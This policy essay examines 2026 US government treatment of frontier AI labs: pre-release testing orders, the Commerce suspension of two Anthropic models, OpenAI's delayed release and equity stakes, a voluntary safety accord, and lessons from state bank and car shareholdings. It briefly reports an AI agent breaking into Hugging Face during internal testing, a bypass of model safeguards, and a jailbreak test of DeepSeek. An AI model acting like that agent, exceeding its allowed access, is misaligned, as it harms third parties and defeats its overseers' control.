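On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), telling officials to design a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on this process authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

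A draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If that lobbying helped shorten the period, it did so even though the government owned no share in any of the companies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted more regulation than Trump had ordered. In an essay reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Critics have long suspected Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt smaller competitors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed that month, built partly from state laws, and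 a draft bill that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress circulated. The administration therefore can't plausibly argue that it avoided binding rules because the leading companies all opposed them.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the method exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger,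 and the government published no evidence to check its account against.

The order was formally an export control but worked like a product recall. Its legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

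Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June, letting approved organisations use Mythos 5. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

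Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of customers, at the government's request. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* attributes the national security concerns to two White House offices, including the Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI had sent its requests for tax credits and industrial loans to the head of that office eight months earlier. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepts the limit as a short-term step but objects to making it the long-term default.

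| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Legal order after release | Request before release |
| Who could use the models | At first nobody, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 | Customers cleared by the government |
| Time until the restriction ended | 18 days | 13 days |
| Earlier conflict with the government | Pentagon blacklisting | None comparable |
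| Offer of shares to the government | None reported | A 5% stake, reported on 2 July |

OpenAI's 5% offer became public on 2 July, and within a week the White House had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). There is no good evidence that the offer sped up the release, although the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic, which had reportedly held no talks about a stake, got its models back two days before the offer was reported, and Altman's earlier pitches for public ownership hadn't spared GPT-5.6 from the request.

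There is also little evidence that the government restricted Anthropic's models because the company would not give up shares. On 5 June Trump named Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking part. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order a week later. But the government also restricted OpenAI, the company keenest on government stakes. The Pentagon dispute is a likelier source of any bias against Anthropic, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation about this at the time. Apart from any bias, the two cases differed in that Anthropic's models were already public when the government learned of the possible bypass.

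OpenAI's cooperation was probably less voluntary than it looked, because the company had just seen the government force a competitor, Anthropic, to withdraw its models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, made the threat fairly plain in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order to Anthropic, and said that no such review was required.

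### A testing framework the public cannot read

The administration finalized its voluntary process for testing AI models in early August. It invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to the White House to review the process, The Information reported, but did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026) describes its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, based on accounts from people familiar with the talks. Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a secure setting where even their own employees have limited access. The process reportedly covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but nobody has clearly defined either condition.

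The arrangement apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of the smaller companies that make them fear customers will prefer government-approved products. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook only the companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on the most advanced models, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

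The secrecy would matter more if the government bought a stake in an AI laboratory. For example, it might own 5% of one company and clear that company's models in 10 days, while a competitor waited 30. Officials might have favoured the government's investment, or the competitor's model might have been more dangerous. Without published criteria or test results, neither the competitor nor the public could tell which.

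### The September argument about slowing down

On 12 September Amodei published another essay that called for regulation and for slower development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could understand the risks. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed it. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. On 14 September, Trump wrote that his presidency was the only guardrail AI needed and that slowing down would help China.

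The companies were less united than their support for the essay suggested. Within days, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a conference in San Francisco that AI companies would pace themselves safely without regulation. According to the same report, Lutnick was eager to counter gloomy talk about AI before the November elections, which gave him a political reason to oppose Amodei, unrelated to shares.

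Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 21 September that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI laboratories if AI causes harm, and that they could "slow down any time they want to". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the laboratories had asked for such a shield the week before, but his word is the only evidence for this.

A government that owned shares in an AI laboratory would have a financial reason to shield it from liability. If a shield stopped victims from claiming $10 billion from the laboratory, a public fund with 5% of its shares would avoid a loss of about $500 million. Bessent had wanted to put donated AI shares into children's savings accounts, yet he publicly refused the shield. His refusal counts a little against the idea that the prospect of owning shares was already shaping policy, though the White House's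 November proposal to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents counts in its favor.

The dispute ended, for the moment, in a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four parts:

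1. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team should check that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator should check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

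Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle AI's growth and rejected calls for guardrails, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord's steps into law, but they were already taking some of them.

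AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post, points out that the accord contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded that month. Its writer suspects that the signatories were drafting future rules to suit themselves. The post also reports that the next day the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contained their AI agents and what the companies disclosed about them. If that report is correct, a regulator used its existing powers despite the lack of new rules.

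### Three explanations for the lack of binding federal rules

If financial interest means owning shares, it explains little of this record. Trump cancelled the testing requirement seven months before the Intel deal, and in September 2026 he rejected new rules for laboratories in which the government still owned no shares. The June restrictions also fit this explanation badly, because they hurt companies whose shares officials hoped to obtain. Lutnick, who signed the order against Anthropic, was one of the Cabinet members arguing over which public fund should hold those shares.

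Broader financial interests are harder to dismiss. At the September event Trump praised AI for the "unbelievable growth" he expected from it, and AI investment was already lifting the economy and share prices. Any president would want that to continue, with or without a public stake. Trump also personally owns Nvidia shares, and the government gets a cut of some chip sales to China. These interests may well make officials reluctant to slow the industry, but they don't depend on the government buying more shares.

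The administration's general dislike of regulation fits the timing much better. It explains the cancelled testing requirement, the attack on state laws and the refusal of licensing in the June order. It doesn't easily explain the 12 June letter, which was about as heavy an intervention as a government can make against a software product. Trump and his officials seem to dislike standing rules in particular, which would constrain them as well as the companies. Trump claimed in September that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, describes the result as an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. Companies can't plan around such a regime, but it lets officials act quickly when a model worries them, which probably appeals to a president who trusts his own judgement.

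Rivalry with China explains why officials acted when they did. They restricted models that were good at hacking, cited the danger of foreign military intelligence, and wrote the order to Anthropic as a limit on foreign users. Trump also cites this rivalry as his reason for not slowing down, and many people outside the administration share the worry. But competing with China doesn't require a government to avoid binding rules. A mandatory test for dangerous hacking ability would protect the United States from China's intelligence services at least as well as a voluntary one. The reported gap for open-weight models is also hard to reconcile with a policy built around China, since China's military could download them.

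Governments therefore seem to lack binding rules mainly because they prefer to act case by case, which they usually justify by citing rivalry. Their shareholdings have had little to do with it so far. That could change, because a government that decides on each release privately would have more opportunity to protect an investment than one bound by a published standard.

### Chinese rules for laboratories with state investors

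China has binding AI rules and owns shares in some of the companies that must follow them. Since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers the main chatbots. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a hidden mark in the file's data, and a visible one where the content might mislead people.

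None of these rules exempts a company because the state owns part of it. The 2023 measures exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. Zhipu may benefit from this, since it mostly installs models on clients' own computers, but a company with no state investors would get the same exemption. Zhipu's chatbot went through registration in 2023 and was in the first group that regulators cleared, along with one from Baidu, a private company. The central government published the labelling rules in March 2025, the same month that investors from three cities put money into Zhipu.

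State investment and binding rules can therefore coexist, though in Zhipu's case they came from different parts of the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which answers to the national leadership, writes the rules, while cities supplied most of the known state money. A city can't exempt a company it has invested in from a national rule, but it may have some influence over enforcement because the Cyberspace Administration's regional offices conduct the first review. The Beijing office handles applications from Zhipu, in which the city's AI fund has invested.

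It is unknown whether reviewers go easier on such companies. The regulator publishes lists of approved services but not the applications it rejected or how long each approval took. The study of Chinese apps by Lin and colleagues is the closest available evidence, but it predates these chatbots.

These rules also deal mainly with what a chatbot says. A technical standard from February 2024, which developers used to prepare for the assessment, lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the state, discrimination and copyright infringement. A company must ask its model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. The standard mentions models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but sets no test for any of these. China's rules are much stricter than America's on content, which the Communist Party has its own reasons to control,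 but much less developed on dangerous capabilities.

A model can pass a content review and still be easy to misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a government competing with China, so independent confirmation would be welcome. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, so favouritism towards a state investment can't explain the weakness.

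## Rules that separate the owner from the regulator

The US Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and houses its AI testing centre. Governments that have owned companies for longer have tried to keep such roles separate, with mixed results.

### What the OECD recommends

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the leading international standard, the non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024). It recommends that governments completely separate ownership from regulation and policymaking, because a state that does both sets the rules for a market in which it also competes. Ideally, one body should hold all the state's shares, and it should report on them every year. The state should explain publicly why it owns each company. Politicians who can influence a company's operating conditions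 should stay off its board, and competitors should be able to sue without fearing retaliation.

The OECD also says the government body that holds the shares should be separate from any department that is a major customer of the company. The Defense Department's deal with MP Materials conflicts with this rule because it made the department a shareholder, lender and customer at once.

But the guidelines apply only to companies that a state controls. They normally leave out companies that a government holds temporarily after a bankruptcy, and they include minority stakes only where something else gives the state control. Intel probably falls outside them, because the government owns about 8% of it and has promised to vote with the board. This gap is unfortunate if Lin and colleagues are right that small stakes can protect a company from regulators without giving the state control.

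| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| A separate body to hold the shares | The regulator also manages the investment | Britain sold its bank shares in an orderly way, but ministers still interfered |
| Non-voting or broadly spread shares | Officials use votes politically or favour one company | Intel's voting agreement limits votes but not phone calls |
| Authority from the legislature | Officials demand shares in return for something they already control | A court has yet to decide whether the Intel stake is legal |
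| Published terms | Officials can hide favours | Intel published its deal, but its defence programme and the AI testing rules remain secret |
| Recusal of officials with private interests | Officials profit from their own decisions | The White House can waive the rule |
| A date for sale | A temporary stake becomes permanent | The United States left General Motors in under five years, while Britain took nearly 17 to leave RBS |
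| A regulator with its own budget and protected leadership | Ministers punish a strict regulator | American presidents can now remove most agency heads |

### Britain's bank shares

After rescuing Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds in 2008, the British government set up UK Financial Investments (UKFI), a Treasury-owned company, to hold its bank shares. UKFI was meant to keep ministers out of the banks' daily business and return the banks to private owners early. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) called these aims sensible but concluded that the government had not met them. Ministers had interfered in both banks, particularly RBS, sometimes directly and sometimes apparently through UKFI. The commission warned that people would increasingly see UKFI as a "fig leaf" for government control.

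It recommended closing UKFI and moving its work into the Treasury, because it doubted that more independence would stop ministers from meddling. This is nearly the opposite of the OECD's advice, but it makes some sense, since voters can at least see who is responsible when a minister openly runs the investment.

The commission found that Lloyds had suffered much less than RBS from public ownership. UKFI managed the state's holdings in both banks, so UKFI's design can't explain the difference. The state owned far more of RBS, 84.4% at the peak, and RBS attracted more public anger over bankers' pay.

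UKFI did better at selling. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013), a minister praised its advice on a share sale. The government later merged it into a larger body, UK Government Investments. The government sold its last shares in RBS, by then called NatWest, on 30 May 2025, according to its announcement *Government completes exit from NatWest*. More than half of the sale proceeds came from a plan that sold shares gradually at market prices. The government recovered £35 billion of the £45.5 billion it had put in. It made about £900 million on Lloyds, according to FStech's *UK government completes exit from NatWest after 17-year bailout* (2025). The loss on RBS is weak evidence against UKFI, because ministers had set the purchase price during a crisis.

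UKFI separated ministers from bankers, so it did little to protect the banks' regulator. The Financial Services Authority, which charged banks fees to fund its work, still fined RBS £87.5 million in February 2013 for rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The state then owned about four-fifths of RBS. Barclays, which had no government shareholder, had paid £59.5 million for similar misconduct. The cases differed in their details, but the regulator did not obviously treat RBS more leniently.

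RBS then recovered £300 million in fines from staff bonuses, according to the UK government's *Government response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013). That made the bankers pay instead of the taxpayers who owned most of the bank.

### The principles for General Motors

The Obama administration relied on four principles, published in 2009, to govern its General Motors shares rather than a separate company to hold them. The government would sell as soon as was practical. It might set conditions at the start, but would then leave daily operations alone and put no government employees on the board. It would vote only on major matters such as choosing directors. An official told CBS News that the government "did not seek or solicit or desire" the shares.

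The administration kept its promise to sell its General Motors shares. Obama (2010), in *Statement by President Obama on General Motors*, welcomed a share offering that cut the government's stake by nearly half, and the Treasury sold its last shares three years later. Selling early meant accepting the market price, even at a loss.

The hands-off promise was harder to keep. Truth on the Market's *Government Ownership of GM* (2009) objected almost immediately that the government included more than the president and his staff. That month, Congressman Barney Frank phoned GM's chief executive, and the company postponed closing a parts warehouse in Massachusetts, Frank's home state. GM's rescue deal also required it to build a small car in an idle American factory. That condition was political too, but the government announced it publicly, which is better than intervening by phone.

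The principles covered how officials should behave as GM shareholders but not regulation, so they gave the car safety agency no protection if someone asked it to go easy on the company. A hands-off owner may also learn nothing about a hidden defect, as the ignition-switch case showed.

### Authority, private interests and independent regulators

A law authorising equity stakes could settle disputes like the one over Intel and make the other safeguards compulsory. A useful addition would be the British approach in HM Treasury's *Financial transaction control framework*, which sends large new investments through expert public bodies and makes departments record expected losses in their own budgets. A minister who buys shares in a weak company then has less money for everything else.

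Federal law already bars most officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, but it exempts the president and allows waivers for others. In a draft House resolution, Casar (2026), who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, counts at least 449 companies with AI ties among the investments of David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser. Sacks received waivers and denied any conflict of interest. Recusal rules can't do much if the White House waives them for the officials with the most at stake.

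Giving a regulator its own budget is not enough either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of through an annual vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, Trump's acting director declined the next payment. Since the court has also let presidents remove the heads of most independent agencies, Congress would struggle to protect an AI regulator from a president who wanted it to be lenient.

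State governments could provide some of the missing independence, because they hold none of the federal government's shares. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the most advanced AI models, would have blocked new state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A revised outline in November would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That change would matter more if the federal government were a shareholder, since a state could enforce a rule that the federal government preferred not to enforce.

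### Promising not to rescue AI companies

Casar's resolution opposes any rescue of insolvent AI companies, whether through emergency loans, guarantees or share purchases. It also opposes special help for financial firms in trouble because of AI losses. Insolvent AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and executives who broke the law or took excessive risks would have to repay their gains. Public help would go to workers and others harmed by a crash.

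Casar and Representative Maxine Waters introduced the resolution on 29 October with 11 other Democrats, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reports that Senator Schiff planned a similar one. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* reports that Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress. However, his resolution would only express the House's opinion.

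A binding ban would be much harder to pass. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants policymakers to prepare before a crash. Scherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges them to get ready to resist companies' demands for help. *The AI bubble could burst*, which he co-wrote, calls for stronger financial safeguards, more transparency and a commitment to no AI bailouts. The safeguards and transparency might do more good than the commitment, because a government that knows who holds the debt is less likely to panic when a borrower defaults.

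Congress has tried to limit rescues before. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve can make emergency loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, with the Treasury secretary's approval, and never to an insolvent company. The law also makes large banks write plans for their own failure, and lets a federal agency take over a failing financial company and impose the losses on its shareholders and creditors. An AI laboratory is not a financial company, so if it failed, it would go to bankruptcy court without such a plan.

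These limits would block an emergency loan to OpenAI alone, but perhaps not a programme for every solvent company with data centre debt. Congress can change the limits quickly. In March 2020 it provided up to $454 billion to support emergency lending, and the Federal Reserve used part of it to buy large companies' bonds. Congress also suspended a 2008 ban on using a Treasury fund to guarantee money market funds.

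A government can also technically keep a promise while helping companies in less visible ways. Casar's resolution partly addresses this by opposing "exceptional regulatory support" for companies facing collapse, but it would not cover favours granted earlier, when a company still looked healthy.

In 2013, British ministers agreed that regulators should have specific powers over bankers' pay when a bank needs state help, and asked the regulator to consider cancelling deferred bonuses and some pension benefits. This safeguard would work even if ministers broke a promise not to rescue a bank. An AI executive who stood to lose years of shares in a rescue would likewise have less reason to count on one.

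### A plan for handing over a failed laboratory

A promise not to rescue a laboratory is more believable if the laboratory's failure would do less damage. Suppose a rescue would cost $20 billion, while a chaotic collapse would cost the country $30 billion because thieves copied the models, government agencies lost services and the safety team scattered. A government would probably pay for the rescue. If a $2 billion handover plan cut the damage to $10 billion, refusing a rescue would cost $12 billion in total. The rescue would no longer be worth it, and lenders could work that out before they lent.

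The plan would need computer leases that a successor could take over and enough cash to keep the computers powered. It would also need a secure custodian for the models and a list of acceptable buyers. A bankruptcy court normally tries to get creditors the best price, so Congress might have to give a safety regulator a veto over the sale.

The staff are harder to hand over because nobody can make them stay. The laboratory could put their wages in a protected account before it got into trouble. Paying 200 safety and security workers for six months, at $1 million a year each, would cost $100 million, a small sum for a company that loses billions. These workers could keep monitoring the models in use, secure the model files and explain known dangers to the buyer. American nuclear operators already have to set aside money for dismantling their reactors, so that it is available even if they get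 into financial trouble.

Experience in banking is a reason for some caution about how much such a plan would achieve. Switzerland had a plan for winding up Credit Suisse, but in March 2023 the government instead backed a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. In a crisis, officials may not trust a plan they have never used, though regular rehearsals would help. A plan for an AI laboratory would also depend on finding a healthy buyer, which would be difficult if the whole industry was in trouble. It would therefore make a refusal to bail out a laboratory more credible mainly when that laboratory failed alone.

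### Public money on condition of safety

Governments can also use money to make companies safer. The CHIPS Act bars companies that accept its grants from materially expanding advanced chipmaking in China and certain other countries for ten years. The Commerce Department defined a material expansion of an existing plant as one that increases its capacity by more than 5%, and it can demand the whole grant back if a company breaks the rule. Intel's 2025 deal kept these limits but dropped the construction milestones.

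That condition is fairly easy to check because factories are large and their capacity can be measured. A contract with an AI laboratory would have to specify which models it covered, what tests they must pass and what would happen if they failed. Two bills in Congress offer starting points. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would require plans for severe risks, incident reports and reviews by independent verification organisations. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Models offered to others must also have earned at least $500 million the year before.

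The second bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and its reporting rule leaves out incidents during structured testing. It might not have covered an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of an unreleased model. A laboratory that wanted public money could close this gap by agreeing in its funding contract to include its internal models.

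The Commerce Department's testing centre could check compliance, but it would have a conflict of interest if the department also held shares in the laboratory. Outside auditors also have a conflict if the laboratory chooses and pays them. The regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the laboratory. Even then, the audit might miss things. Nat Purser, who now works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

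Enforcement would show whether the government could keep its roles as owner and regulator separate. Suppose it has paid $4 billion for 4% of a laboratory, and an auditor finds that the company skipped a required test. If the government demanded its money back, the laboratory might be unable to pay, and the demand could make the shares worthless. If it ordered a delay that cut the company's value by a fifth, its stake would lose $800 million. It would therefore probably prefer to impose a fine, even when a delay would be safer, just as a part-owner of a carmaker would probably prefer a fine to a recall.

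The American evidence is mixed. Officials sold exceptions to their own chip export rules, but they also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models while the administration was discussing public stakes in AI laboratories. A government might well act on a danger that alarms it yet overlook a company's missed test or late report.

Paying in instalments would help, because withholding the next payment is easier than recovering the last one. Support without shares would help more, because the government would have no shares that could lose value if it delayed the support. For example, if Congress granted the tax credit that OpenAI requested for data centres, the government could withhold it until the auditor approved the company's safety tests.
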